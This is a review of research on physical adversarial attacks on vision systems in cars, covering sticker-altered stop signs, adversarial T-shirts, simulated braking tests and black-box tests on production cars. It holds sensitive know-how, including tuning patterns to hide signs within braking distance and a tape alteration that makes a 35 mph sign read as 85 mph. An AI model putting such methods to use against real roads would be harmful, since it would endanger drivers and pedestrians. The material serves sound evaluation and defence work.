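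EOT guarantees nothing outside the chosen distribution. For the turtle, the simulation included every rotation but varied the camera distance only from 2.5 to 3.0 units, a factor of 1.2. When a car approaches a stop sign from 40 feet to 5 feet, the distance changes by a factor of eight. A wider distribution generally requires a more visible change to the object.

The two teams disagreed about how to represent the physical world. Eykholt and colleagues included real photographs because simulated changes can miss physical effects. Athalye and colleagues objected that taking and preparing many photographs of each object can be expensive, and that the approach doesn't extend easily to three-dimensional shapes. The teams also handled printing differently. The colour errors of Athalye and colleagues' 3D printer varied from print to print, so they added random colour errors to T instead of restricting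 the palette.

### The two stages

Eykholt and colleagues built two classifiers for their test. LISA-CNN, a small network, classifies the 17 most common signs in a US dataset and got 91 per cent of its test images right. GTSRB-CNN classifies German signs and got 95.7 per cent right. The team had no German stop signs for physical experiments, so they replaced the stop signs in the German dataset with American ones.

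In the lab stage, they photographed each sign from 15 positions:

- from 5 feet (1.5 metres), at 0, 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees
- from 10 feet, at 0, 15 and 30 degrees
- from 15 and 20 feet, at 0 and 15 degrees
- from 25, 30 and 40 feet (12 metres), head-on.

The attack succeeded at a position if the classifier gave the altered sign the label the attacker wanted and classified the clean sign correctly from the same place. A position where it misclassified the clean sign would have counted as neither a success nor a failure, but there were none.

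For the road stage, the team mounted a phone in a car and drove along a straight track at no more than 20 miles per hour, recording from about 250 feet (76 metres) away until the car passed the sign. They assumed that a car would not classify every frame, so they used every tenth one. Using every fifteenth made no significant difference. In both stages, they cropped each image to the sign by hand.

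| Alteration | Classifier | Lab positions | Frames from the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster covering the stop sign | LISA-CNN | 15 of 15 (100%) | 100% |
| Abstract stickers on the stop sign | LISA-CNN | 15 of 15 (100%) | 84.8% |
| Stickers in the form of graffiti | LISA-CNN | 10 of 15 (67%) | no result given |
| Altered arrow on a right-turn sign | LISA-CNN | 11 of 15 (73%) | no result given |
| Abstract stickers on the stop sign | GTSRB-CNN | 12 of 15 (80%) | 87.5% |

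The stickers fooled GTSRB-CNN more often from the moving car than in the lab. The choice of lab positions may partly explain the difference. A third of them were only 5 feet from the sign, and three of those were at steep angles.

### What the percentages count

Each percentage is the share of cropped images that received one particular wrong label. If the classifier had labeled the sign "Yield" instead of "Speed Limit 45", the attack would have counted as a failure, even though the label would still have been wrong.

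The 100 per cent success rate for the abstract stickers comes from 15 photographs, and in some of them the chosen label only narrowly beat "Stop". From 5 feet at 45 degrees, LISA-CNN gave "Speed Limit 45" a confidence of 0.37 and "Stop" 0.31. The results also depended on cropping. When the team used partly random crops that still contained most of the sign, the stickers produced the chosen label in 70 per cent of cases on LISA-CNN and 60 per cent on GTSRB-CNN. The rates for any wrong label were 90 and 100 per cent, respectively.

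The lab positions are also very close to the sign for a driving test. A car braking at a comfortable 3 metres per second squared needs about 13 metres to stop from 20 miles per hour, so it would have to start braking before it reached any of the 15 positions. The road test covers longer distances, but its 84.8 per cent figure combines errors made before and after the braking point. The sample is also probably small. If the phone recorded 30 frames per second, a steady approach at 20 miles per hour would yield only about 26 sampled frames, all of one sign on one stretch of road.

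The headline result therefore applies to one small classifier and one altered sign. The test did not require a detector to find the sign in the scene or a vehicle to act on the classifier's output. Researchers later tested hidden signs in complete driving systems and tested the stickers against production cars.

### Do the stickers fool a detector?

A detector has to locate each object in a scene and draw a box around it before labelling it. In the same year, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that attacks would fail against detectors in moving cars. A pattern might work from one distance, but the car's camera would capture the sign from many others, and a majority vote over the frames would give the right answer.

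They used three standard attack methods to alter 100 images of stop signs, printed the results on office paper, and ran YOLO, a widely used detector, on photographs of the prints. From 0.5 metres, YOLO found 65 per cent of the clean signs but only 29 per cent of those altered by an iterative method similar to PGD. From 1.5 metres, it found 28 per cent of the clean signs and 27 per cent of the altered ones, so the attack had almost no effect. They also attached larger prints, still smaller than a stop sign, to a real sign and drove towards it. YOLO rarely misread these prints.

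This is weak evidence against physical attacks in general. None of the three methods accounted for changes in distance, and at 1.5 metres the detector missed most of the unaltered signs too. The same experiment also included a counterexample, a coarser pattern that the team had designed against a classifier and that worked better from farther away. YOLO found 47 per cent of the signs with this pattern at 0.5 metres and 7 per cent at 1.5 metres, compared with 67 and 30 per cent of the unaltered signs.

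Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) raised a stronger objection, to the sticker attack itself, in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. They ran the detectors YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the images and videos of the RP2 signs, and both detected the altered signs about as well as real ones. They attributed the attack's success against the classifier to cropping. A tight crop, resized to the classifier's 32 by 32 pixels, makes a distant sign look much like a near one. A detector's boxes are less accurate, so the pattern shifts around inside them, and the detector may also use the sign's surroundings.

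But the designers of the stickers hadn't made them to fool a detector, so the critics had tested a transfer attack. Its failure couldn't show that an attack designed for detectors would fail. The critics acknowledged this, and claimed only that nobody had yet produced a working attack on detectors.

Two months later, three of the four critics reported printed stop signs that could fool a detector. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) lowered Faster R-CNN's average stop-sign score over frames from 12 videos, then printed three of the resulting signs. Two fooled the detector only occasionally. The third, which had a much more extreme pattern, worked better, but the researchers cautioned that poor contrast with a tree behind it may have helped.

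### Attacks designed for detectors

In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018), the RP2 team replied with a hiding attack on YOLO v2. This version divides an image into 19 by 19 cells and proposes five boxes for each, or 1,805 in all. The team therefore replaced the classifier loss with the highest stop-sign probability in any box. If that probability is low enough, the detector reports no stop sign. They also placed and rotated the sign at random during the optimisation and penalised differences between neighbouring pixels, since smoother patterns worked from farther away.

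The researchers filmed each sign starting from 30 feet (9 metres) away until it left the picture. They then ran the same videos through Faster R-CNN to test whether the attack transferred to another detector. The table gives the frames in which each detector missed the sign.

| Detector and place | Poster | Stickers |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2, indoors | 202 of 236 (86%) | 210 of 247 (85%) |
| YOLO v2, outdoors | 156 of 215 (73%) | 146 of 230 (63%) |
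| Faster R-CNN, indoors | 189 of 220 (86%) | 146 of 248 (59%) |
| Faster R-CNN, outdoors | 84 of 209 (40%) | 47 of 249 (19%) |

Under a majority vote over all the frames, the attack would still have hidden the sign from YOLO v2, even outdoors, but not from Faster R-CNN outdoors. An early version of an attack that makes detectors report objects that aren't there was much less consistent. Stickers on a wall and a cupboard made YOLO v2 detect stop signs in 25 to 79 per cent of frames, depending on the video.

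In *ShapeShifter*, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) applied EOT directly to Faster R-CNN. They changed only the red part of the sign so that people could still read the white letters. For the road test, they put a real stop sign next to the altered one as a control and drove towards both from about 200 feet (60 metres) at 5 to 15 miles per hour. They tested three designs this way and examined all 1,217 frames. The detector found the real sign in every frame but recognised the altered one as a stop sign only once. In most of the other frames it detected nothing where the altered sign stood, and in the rest it reported a person, a sports ball or a bird.

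In the lab, Chen and colleagues reused the 15 positions of the RP2 test. Their "person" sign succeeded from 14 of them, or 93 per cent, when only the detector's most confident answer counted. But the detector still reported a stop sign from three positions, sometimes alongside a person. If any stop-sign detection counts as a failed attack, the success rate is 80 per cent. The second rule seems better suited to a car, which should presumably stop if it detects a stop sign and a person in the same place.

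These experiments refute the claim that changing distance protects a detector, at least when the attacker has its weights. The attacks did not transfer reliably to other detectors. Chen and colleagues ran seven other detectors on the 15 photographs of their third design, which had no particular target label, and six of the seven detected a stop sign in every photograph. The patterns were also conspicuous, and they expected that people would probably notice the changes but still recognise a stop sign.

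The results also depend on the detector's cut-off, the confidence score below which it discards a possible object. A higher cut-off makes a hiding attack easier, because the attack only has to push the score below it. Eykholt and colleagues used 0.1 for YOLO v2 and 0.8 for Faster R-CNN, while Chen and colleagues used 0.3. An acceptance test should fix the cut-off in advance, because a supplier could otherwise lower it for the test and raise it afterwards to avoid false alarms.

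### Losses between the file and the T-shirt

Kurakin and colleagues compared digital attacks with attacks printed on flat, still paper. In *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) made the same comparison for a pattern on clothing, which wrinkles as its wearer walks. To model the wrinkles, they first printed a checkerboard on a T-shirt, filmed people wearing it, and tracked how its corners moved from frame to frame as the cloth stretched and folded. They then fitted smooth distortions to those movements and included them among the transformations in EOT.

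They printed a palette, compared 960 pairs of digital and printed colours, and fitted a formula that predicts the printed colour from the digital one. The formula replaced the non-printability score, which they dropped because its weight was hard to choose and it made the optimisation difficult.

A frame counted as a success only if the detector missed the wearer but detected another person in ordinary clothes. This rule excluded frames in which the detector was failing anyway. The digital test pasted the pattern into videos of people wearing the checkerboard, and the physical test used 24 videos of people in printed shirts.

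| Pattern | Detector | Digital success | Physical success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier patch, designed for cardboard | YOLOv2 | 24% | 18% |
| New pattern without the wrinkle model | YOLOv2 | 48% | 37% |
| New pattern with the wrinkle model | YOLOv2 | 74% | 57% |
| Earlier patch, designed for cardboard | Faster R-CNN | 22% | 14% |
| New pattern without the wrinkle model | Faster R-CNN | 34% | 26% |
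| New pattern with the wrinkle model | Faster R-CNN | 61% | 47% |

In five of the six rows, the physical rate is 75 to 77 per cent of the digital one. The videos for the digital test came from the scenes in which the team had developed the pattern, but some of those for the physical test showed new places and people, so part of the loss may come from the change of scene rather than from printing. Against YOLOv2, the best shirt succeeded in 64 per cent of frames indoors and 47 per cent outdoors.

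The shirt worked in 63 per cent of frames when the wearer ran in place but in only 32 per cent when he sat and hid part of the pattern. Its success rate dropped sharply at 30 degrees from head-on, and beyond 7 metres the camera could no longer capture the pattern clearly.

### Printing, distance and light in recent tests

*Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) reports a much larger loss for printed stickers than for the T-shirt, so the T-shirt's ratio is not a general conversion factor. Digital patches lowered the average confidence of object detectors from 0.97 to 0.66, but the printed versions lowered it only to 0.90, so less than a quarter of the effect survived. With the cut-off of 0.7 from the T-shirt study, a detector would discard an object at 0.66 and report one at 0.90. On average, 99.34 per cent of the pixels differed between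 the digital and printed patches, but that count includes even tiny differences, so it is little help in identifying which ones weakened the attack.

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) measured how distance and light affect an attack with a printed patch, using 540 frames taken with a recent phone. Average precision combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are correct. It rose from 60 to 85 per cent as the distance increased from 0 to 9 metres, which means the attack became weaker. The attack also weakened as the light increased through five levels. A test in bright light alone could therefore make a detector look more robust than it is in dim light.

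Printed patches changed the ranking of defences too. Most defences that did well on digital images also did well on the printed patch, but PAD, a method that finds and removes patches, did worse than many of the others. It often mistook people for patches, which caused the detector to make errors. In a pedestrian detector, these errors could be worse than the attack.

Attack designers have tried to make patches less dependent on distance by building them from larger areas of colour instead of individual pixels. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) reports that this made attacks more effective in digital tests and in most physical scenarios. But the best patches were still sensitive to light and to the person's pose and position relative to the camera, and once printed, they often failed against other models. Testing has progressed less than attack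 design, and according to *AdvScene*, the evaluation of physical attacks was still limited in 2026.

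## Hidden stop signs in a complete driving system

A car can miss a stop sign in most of its camera images and still detect it in time to stop. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested whether attacks that hide a stop sign from a detector make a simulated car drive past it. The strongest earlier attack hid the sign in 71 per cent of images on average. But at 25 to 35 miles per hour, none of the earlier attacks caused a stop-sign violation in any setting where the car reliably stopped for an unaltered sign. When the researchers redesigned the attacks around the car's braking distance, the car drove past the stop line in about 70 per cent of runs.

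### From the sign to the brakes

Wang and colleagues use the term "system model" for everything that links the printed sign to the car's movement. Their test worked like this:

1. They printed full-size stop signs, placed them at the roadside, and filmed them with a phone from 45 metres away down to 4 metres. They split this distance into nine intervals, most of them 5 metres long, and ran each detector on at least 400 frames per interval.
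2. They simulated the drive in SVL, a driving simulator. For each simulated image, the software randomly deleted the detection of the sign, using the miss rate they had measured at that distance.
3. A tracker received the remaining detections. It registers an object after several detections in a row and deletes it after several misses in a row.
4. A planner from Baidu Apollo, a complete self-driving system, planned the car's path and speed. A controller from OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system, applied the brakes.
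5. A run counted as a violation if the car crossed the stop line. The car made ten runs at each speed, from random starting positions.

The researchers tested RP2, the attack behind the stop-sign stickers, and two later attacks, SIB and FTE. They couldn't get the original code, so they rebuilt RP2 and FTE and printed sign images that SIB's designers shared. Their version of RP2 hid the sign in 61.0 per cent of frames under the original test conditions, close to the original result.

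| Attack and detector | Clean sign missed | Altered sign missed |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 on YOLO v2 | 66% | 71% |
| SIB on YOLO v3 | 44% | 53% |
| FTE on YOLO v3 | 44% | 53% |
| FTE on YOLO v5 | 26% | 41% |
| SIB on Faster R-CNN | 0% | 5% |

The rates for the clean sign are simple averages over the nine intervals, and the study's attack rates match the same calculation. YOLO v2 never detected even the clean sign from more than 20 metres away, so the attack accounts for only about 5 percentage points of the 71 per cent.

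The study's main table lists zero violations for every attack at all three speeds. A later table includes only settings where the car always stopped for a clean sign. It leaves out YOLO v2 at 30 and 35 miles per hour and YOLO v3 at 35, so in those settings the car apparently sometimes failed to stop even without an attack.

### Which missed detections matter

The distance a car needs to stop is

d = v² / 2a

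where v is its speed and a is its deceleration. Thirty miles per hour is 13.4 metres per second, so a car that brakes at 3.4 metres per second squared needs about 26 metres. Wang and colleagues treat 3.4 as a safe deceleration and 6.0 as the maximum.

| Speed | Braking at 3.4 m/s² | Braking at 6.0 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 18 m | 10 m |
| 30 mph | 26 m | 15 m |
| 35 mph | 36 m | 20 m |

To make the gently braking car overrun the stop line from 30 miles per hour, the attacker must keep the sign hidden until the car is less than 26 metres away. If the detector first finds the sign at 20 metres, the car crosses the line at about 15 miles per hour. Hiding the sign for the last 20 metres too would make the car cross faster but wouldn't change the number of violations. If the car has already detected the sign and started braking, later missed detections also add little, provided the planner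 doesn't discard the sign and release the brakes.

The earlier attacks mostly hid the sign when the car was too far away for it to matter. SIB hid it from YOLO v3 in every image taken from more than 25 metres away, but in only about 10 per cent of images taken from between 15 and 20 metres. The study gives the braking distance at 30 miles per hour as about 15 metres, a deceleration of 6.0 metres per second squared, so the car still had time to detect the sign before it had to brake.

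The tracker's effect can be estimated. Suppose the camera takes 20 images a second and the tracker needs four detections in a row, as in Baidu Apollo. At 30 miles per hour, the car takes about seven images between 20 and 15 metres. If the detector finds the sign in each image with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least four detections in a row is

p⁴ × (1 + 3(1 − p))

For SIB, p is 0.904 and the chance is 86 per cent, even without counting earlier detections. The other 14 per cent isn't negligible, and ten runs are too few to rule out a true violation rate that high, because it would still produce ten runs without a violation about one time in five. Thousands of runs would have been feasible in a simulation.

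### The redesigned attack

Wang and colleagues found two faults in the earlier designs. The first was the mix of sign sizes on which the attackers optimised their patterns. A sign of width L at distance D appears in the image with width

s = f × L / D

where f is the camera's focal length. If the sign is 100 pixels wide at 10 metres, it is 50 pixels wide at 20 metres and 25 at 40. At constant speed, the car spends twice as long between 40 and 20 metres as between 20 and 10, so two-thirds of the images show a sign of 25 to 50 pixels and one-third show a larger one. Earlier attackers had drawn sizes evenly from a range. In this example, that would reverse the proportions and put most of the effort into close-up views. The redesigned attack instead draws each size with a probability proportional to 1/s².

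The second fault was the range itself. The researchers designed one pattern for signs 30 to 100 pixels wide and another for signs 30 to 416 pixels wide, then compared them in simulation. The wide-range pattern hid the sign in 98.6 per cent of images from 4 to 5 metres, where the car can no longer stop, but in only 1.0 per cent from 15 to 20 metres. The narrow-range pattern hid it in 6.7 per cent of images at the shorter distances and 81.1 per cent at the longer ones. The redesigned attack therefore covers only distances from the car's braking distance to the farthest point where the detector sometimes finds an unaltered sign.

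With both changes, the attacks caused these violation rates:

| Attack and detector | 25 mph | 30 mph | 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 on YOLO v2 | 100% | not compared | not compared |
| FTE on YOLO v3 | 40% | 100% | not compared |
| FTE on YOLO v5 | 10% | 80% | 100% |

That is 43 violations in 60 runs. Changing only the mix of sizes gave 12 violations, and changing only the range gave 17. Averaged over the three attacks, the share of images in which the detector missed the sign rose from 55 to 74 per cent over all distances, but from 31 to 69 per cent within the range that matters.

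The car was safer at lower speeds because it could stop in a shorter distance. At 25 miles per hour it needs about 10 metres to stop, and YOLO v5 still detected the sign in 96 per cent of images between 10 and 15 metres. The redesigned attack caused no violations at this speed until the researchers added a term that makes the pattern smoother, which raised the violation rate to 10 per cent.

The tracker formula fits the 80 per cent result well. Between 20 and 15 metres, YOLO v5 detected the redesigned sign in 53 per cent of images. That gives a 19 per cent chance of four detections in a row, and therefore a violation rate of about 81 per cent. A tracker that needs only three detections in a row would register the sign 41 per cent of the time. It would also register more false detections, so the car might brake for signs that don't exist.

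### Other trackers, weaker brakes and pedestrians

The zero violation rate for the earlier attacks depends on hard braking. Wang and colleagues varied the tracker and the brakes for the FTE attack on YOLO v5 at 35 miles per hour, again with ten runs per setting. Each cell in the table gives the violation rate for the earlier attack, then for the redesigned one.

| Detections to register / misses to delete | Braking at 3.4 m/s² | Braking at 6.0 m/s² |
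|---|---|---|
| 4 / 6 | 20%, then 100% | 0%, then 100% |
| 3 / 5 | 50%, then 100% | 0%, then 90% |
| 4 / 40 | 40%, then 100% | 0%, then 100% |

With gentle braking, the earlier attack alone could have made the car fail an acceptance test. The differences between trackers in the gentle-braking column could easily be due to chance. The column also doesn't fit the simple braking formula. At 3.4 metres per second squared the car needs 36 metres to stop, and YOLO v5 never detected the attacked sign from more than 35 metres away, so every run should have ended in a violation. Perhaps the setting limited only the planned braking, and the simulated car could brake harder when necessary.

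A tracker that keeps an object for 40 images after its last detection keeps it for two seconds at 20 images a second. A car at 35 miles per hour travels 31 metres in that time, so a sign detected from far away could still be tracked when the car passes the point where it must start braking. But the tracker must register the sign first, and the redesigned attack usually prevents that.

The earlier attacks on pedestrian detection were already dangerous. Across three detectors and three speeds, the simulated car hit the wearer of the original adversarial T-shirt in 47 per cent of runs and the wearer of the redesigned shirt in 82 per cent. The researchers pasted these patterns into real video instead of printing them, so the figures don't include the drop in success that printing caused in the shirt's first test.

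### Newer defences and fake signs

In *AdROD*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested a defence against attacks, including the redesigned one. Their software generates new detectors at random for each image and combines the results, so the attacker can't know which detectors the car will use. They report that, in simulation, the defended car stopped safely at a patched stop sign.

The defence slows detection, though. On a small vehicle computer, one detector processed 66.9 images a second, while a group of ten processed 5.4. At that rate, a car going 30 miles per hour travels 2.5 metres between images, so if the tracker needs four detections in a row, the car travels at least another 7 metres after the first one. Wu and colleagues therefore offer a mode that starts the extra detectors only when a tracked object suddenly disappears. An attack that hides the sign from the beginning might not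 trigger this mode, because there would be no tracked object to lose.

Attacks that use fake signs can also succeed or fail in a complete driving system. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an appearing attack called DiffSign and a test of it in CARLA, another driving simulator. The car stopped for DiffSign's fake stop sign in every trial and never stopped for the fake signs from earlier attacks.

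### Driving models without a separate tracker

An end-to-end driving model learns to turn sensor data directly into a path or control commands. It may not keep a list of tracked objects that persists through a few bad images. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) tested two such models, Transfuser and Interfuser, in the CARLA simulator. The tests were closed-loop, so each control command affected the car's next sensor input. Both models drove the same 1,130-metre route through dense traffic.

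The attackers had no access to the models and altered only the camera images, leaving the road signs, lidar and other sensors untouched. One attack blurred the images, as sound waves can do by disturbing a camera's stabiliser. Another added coloured stripes like those from electromagnetic interference, and the third made small digital changes meant to produce ghost objects.

The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each offence, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.8 for running a stop sign. This table gives the scores for the blur attack.

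| Images blurred | Transfuser | Interfuser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74 |
| Every 11th | 36 | 70 |
| Every 4th | 18 | 26 |
| All | 0.1 | 1.5 |

Transfuser had two collisions when only every 11th image was blurred, about two images a second. A tracker that deletes an object after missing it in six images would easily keep the object through gaps that short. Interfuser, which has a separate safety controller that can restrict its commands, had a smaller drop in performance, but it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time even without an attack.

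These results suggest that end-to-end models don't automatically keep the protection a tracker provides, but they can't show whether this holds for hidden signs. The scores are also erratic. With medium-strength stripes, Transfuser scored 100 when every fourth image was affected and 21.6 when only every 11th was. Sahu and colleagues attribute this partly to where the stripes fell and note that the simulator has some randomness. The figures appear to come from one drive per setting, which is too few to set a pass mark.

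The score would also be a poor pass mark. A car that ran one stop sign but otherwise drove perfectly would score 80. Under continuous strong stripes, Transfuser covered about 3 metres without an offence and scored 0.26, roughly the same as when it had 11 collisions under continuous blur.

*Off the Rails* (2026) shows a similar problem with measuring success. It tested four end-to-end planners on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives. On one recording, a patch designed to cause collisions had a 100 per cent success rate against all four. A patch with a random texture also scored 100 per cent against one of them, even though it didn't raise that planner's collision rate.

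Tests on hardware can include real delays, but small robot cars are a limited substitute for a road vehicle. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) used cars that follow a track at 1 to 2 metres per second, with one network that chooses the point to steer towards. They ran ten trials per attack, each with 5 seconds of normal driving and 8 seconds of attack. The average steering deviation was 0.018 without an attack, 0.27 with FGSM, 0.42 with PGD, and 0.27 when a projector cast false lane lines onto the track.

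All of these attacks except the projector require the attacker to have already broken into the car's software. PGD ran on the car's computer and cut its frame rate by 68.5 per cent, so slow processing may have caused some of the deviation. The researchers didn't measure lane departures or collisions. At 2 metres per second, a car braking at 3.4 metres per second squared stops in 0.6 metres, so these trials reveal little about whether a road car would detect a sign in time to stop.

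### Simulation as acceptance evidence

Wang and colleagues partly avoided the mismatch between simulated and printed patterns by filming real prints and using the measured miss rates in the simulation. They also cite earlier work in which results from the SVL simulator correlated well with tests on real vehicles. But they filmed with one phone on sunny days, and a car's camera may detect signs from a different distance.

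Their method also treats each miss as independent, whereas real misses probably cluster, for example while glare covers the sign. If a detector independently misses the sign in half of all images, the chance of missing it in any particular six in a row is 1.6 per cent, but if the misses come in one long block, the tracker will almost certainly delete the sign. Replaying the recorded sequence of detections would preserve these clusters.

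The results depend just as much on the driving software. Wang and colleagues built their test system from parts of several others. They acknowledge that they didn't test commercial systems and that their attack requires full access to the detector. A change to the tracker, planner or brakes would require a new test, as would a change of camera.

A real car may also have protections that the simulation leaves out, and leaving them out can make an attack look more dangerous than it is. Some production cars store signs they have detected, and a map can include a stop sign that the camera misses. Wang and colleagues suggest checking camera detections of pedestrians against lidar. But adding such a backup to the simulation can hide a weakness. If the simulated map lists every stop sign, the car may pass the test even when its detector fails completely, and that result wouldn't apply to a temporary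 sign at roadworks.

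## Black-box tests on four production cars

The simulated test of hidden stop signs used public detectors, so the researchers could use the detectors' weights to design attacks and could record every missed sign. Car makers keep their detectors secret, and someone who rents a production car can usually see only what it displays and how it drives, so any attack on its sign recognition has to be a black-box test. By 2020, two security teams had fooled production Teslas by changing what the cars' cameras captured.

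### Earlier tests on Teslas

Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes attacks on one Model S. The team had already broken into the car's driving computer, so they could submit their own images and read the neural networks' scores. One target was the automatic wipers, which a network switches on after estimating from a camera image how likely the windscreen is to be wet. Each query took at least a second, which was too slow for the standard black-box methods the team tried, so they started with 50 random noise patterns and repeatedly moved each one towards the best patterns found so far. This raised the wetness score of one image from 0.01 to 0.82 on a scale of 0 to 1. They then ran the search on a television screen in front of the car, and the resulting picture started the wipers.

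The team's lane tests matter more for driving. To make the car miss a lane line, they had to surround the line with patches so conspicuous that a driver would probably notice them. Creating a false lane required only a few small stickers on the road at an intersection. With Autosteer on, the car treated the stickers as a continuation of its lane and drove into the lane for oncoming traffic. The paper doesn't report the number of attempts, so readers can't calculate a success rate.

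Tesla replied, in a statement Tencent Keen Security Lab published with its findings, that a driver can override Autopilot at any time with the steering wheel or brakes and should be prepared to do so. If the driver counts as part of the safety system, a test has to measure how quickly drivers notice and correct the error, which Keen Lab's test didn't do.

In 2020, the security company McAfee reported an attack on speed limit signs. Its researchers designed stickers to fool their own webcam-based classifier, then tried them on a 2016 Tesla Model S and a 2016 Model X. Both cars had a sign-reading camera system from Mobileye, a supplier whose cameras were in more than 40 million vehicles. With the stickers on, the system read a 35 mph sign as 85 mph. The researchers then removed stickers to find out when the attack would stop working. It still worked with a single strip of black tape, about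 2 inches long, that extended the middle of the 3.

Fooling the surrogate webcam classifier had taken four stickers in particular places, so the surrogate was harder to fool than the car. A tester who relied on the surrogate alone would have overestimated the car's robustness.

When the driver double-tapped the cruise control lever, the car took the false reading of 85 mph as its set speed and accelerated. MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* reported that both cars sped up by 50 mph, but according to McAfee, the testers braked well before the car reached 85 mph.

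### The test protocol

Both demonstrations used only Teslas, so they didn't show how other makers' cars would perform. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested published attacks on four cars from different makers, all from model years 2023 and 2024. Ningfei Wang had also led the simulation study of hidden stop signs.

The team borrowed or rented the cars and agreed with the manufacturers not to identify them. They list five candidates: a Tesla Model 3, a Toyota Camry, a Nissan Sentra, a Mazda CX-30 and a Hyundai Tucson. One is a decoy they didn't test, and they call the other four C1 to C4.

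They chose hiding attacks because a car that misses signs has lost the benefit of sign recognition altogether. Three published hiding attacks had already transferred from one detector to another in physical tests. These were RP2, SIB and FTE, the same three as in the simulation study. None had public code, so the team rebuilt them with advice from the original designers. The test then worked like this:

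1. They prepared each attack on two surrogate models, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, for two signs, a stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit sign. That gave 12 altered signs. Two unaltered signs served as controls.
2. They put up one sign at a time on the empty roof of a car park, on sunny afternoons between 1 and 4 o'clock. A light meter confirmed that the light stayed between 25,000 and 30,000 lux.
3. They drove towards the sign from about 50 metres away, farther than the car could detect an unaltered sign. They drove at 5 mph, the roof's speed limit.
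4. They watched what the car displayed, and made three runs with each sign.

The displays did not show in real time what the camera detected. A car that recognised speed limits showed the new limit only when it was halfway past the sign, where the new limit starts to apply. The display has to show a stop sign before the car reaches it. The team therefore counted each approach as one attempt, and the attack succeeded if the car failed to display the correct sign when the driver needed it.

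C1 recognised only stop signs, C3 and C4 recognised only speed limits, and C2 recognised both. That makes five functions to attack. With six altered signs for each, the test had 30 combinations and 90 attack runs.

### Two successes in 30 combinations

The cars displayed the unaltered signs in all 15 control runs. This table gives the number of successful attacks.

| Attack and surrogate | C1, stop sign | C2, stop sign | C2, C3 and C4, speed limit |
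|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 on YOLO v5 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
| RP2 on Faster R-CNN | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
| SIB on YOLO v5 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
| SIB on Faster R-CNN | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
| FTE on YOLO v5 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
| FTE on Faster R-CNN | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 9 |

Twenty-eight combinations never succeeded and two always did, so the overall success rate was 6 in 90, or 6.67 per cent. The original papers reported transfer rates of 18.9 per cent for RP2, 46.1 for SIB and 89.8 for FTE, an average of 51.6 per cent. The papers' rates are averages over video frames, while the car test counted whole approaches.

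The published transfer rates were also poor predictors of which attacks would work. FTE had the highest rate by far and had worked against an unnamed production car in its designers' tests, but it failed in all 30 runs. RP2 had the lowest rate but produced one of the two reliable attacks.

The choice of surrogate mattered just as much. RP2 fooled C2 only when the team prepared it on Faster R-CNN, and SIB only when they used YOLO v5. A tester who tried only one of the six altered stop signs on C2 would have had a two in three chance of finding no weakness. An attacker who learns of a sign that works will use it every time, so C2's average of 33 per cent understates the danger to its stop-sign function.

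Wang and colleagues could only guess why C2's stop-sign recognition was so vulnerable. They suggest that the manufacturer may have wanted fewer false alarms, which would fit a high confidence cut-off. A high cut-off makes hiding attacks easier. They also suggest that manufacturers may be slow to adopt newer detector designs. Neither suggestion would explain why C2 read the altered speed limit signs correctly, unless its maker had set up the two functions differently.

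Maps are an unlikely explanation for the failed attacks. No map would include a temporary sign on a car park roof, and the researchers found no evidence that any of the candidate brands combined the camera with another source for reading signs.

### Cars that remember signs

The team then looked for a reason why the attacks had done so much worse on cars than on public detectors. They found that some of the cars remembered signs, and they tested this as follows:

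1. They parked the car and showed it a sign at the roadside for 1 or 3 seconds.
2. They hid the sign and waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds.
3. They drove past the place where the sign had been and watched the display.

C2, C3 and C4 still had the sign in memory after a minute. For a speed limit, the display changed as the car passed the spot where the sign had been. For a stop sign, C2 kept the sign on display until it had passed the spot. C1 dropped the stop sign from memory every time.

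An ordinary tracker keeps an object for at most about 3 seconds after the last detection. These three cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed its position, however long that takes. Wang and colleagues call this spatial memorisation.

The car's memory of detected signs makes hiding attacks harder. If the camera detects the sign correctly even once during the approach, the car stores it, and hiding it afterwards has no effect. The same memory helps an appearing attack, because a false sign that is detected only briefly stays in memory until the car has passed it.

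### From frames to a whole approach

To estimate this effect without buying more cars, the team derived two formulas that convert success rates per frame into success rates per approach. Suppose a car can detect a sign from 30 metres away, drives at 12 metres per second (27 mph), and has to see the sign for half a second to store it. It covers 6 metres in that time, so the approach contains five segments in which it could store the sign.

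Suppose also that the attack succeeds in each segment with a probability of 50 per cent, independently of the others. A hiding attack has to succeed in all five, and the chance of that is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.03

or about 3 per cent. An appearing attack fails only if it fails in all five, so it succeeds with a probability of 1 − 0.03, or about 97 per cent. A test that averaged over frames would report 50 per cent for both attacks.

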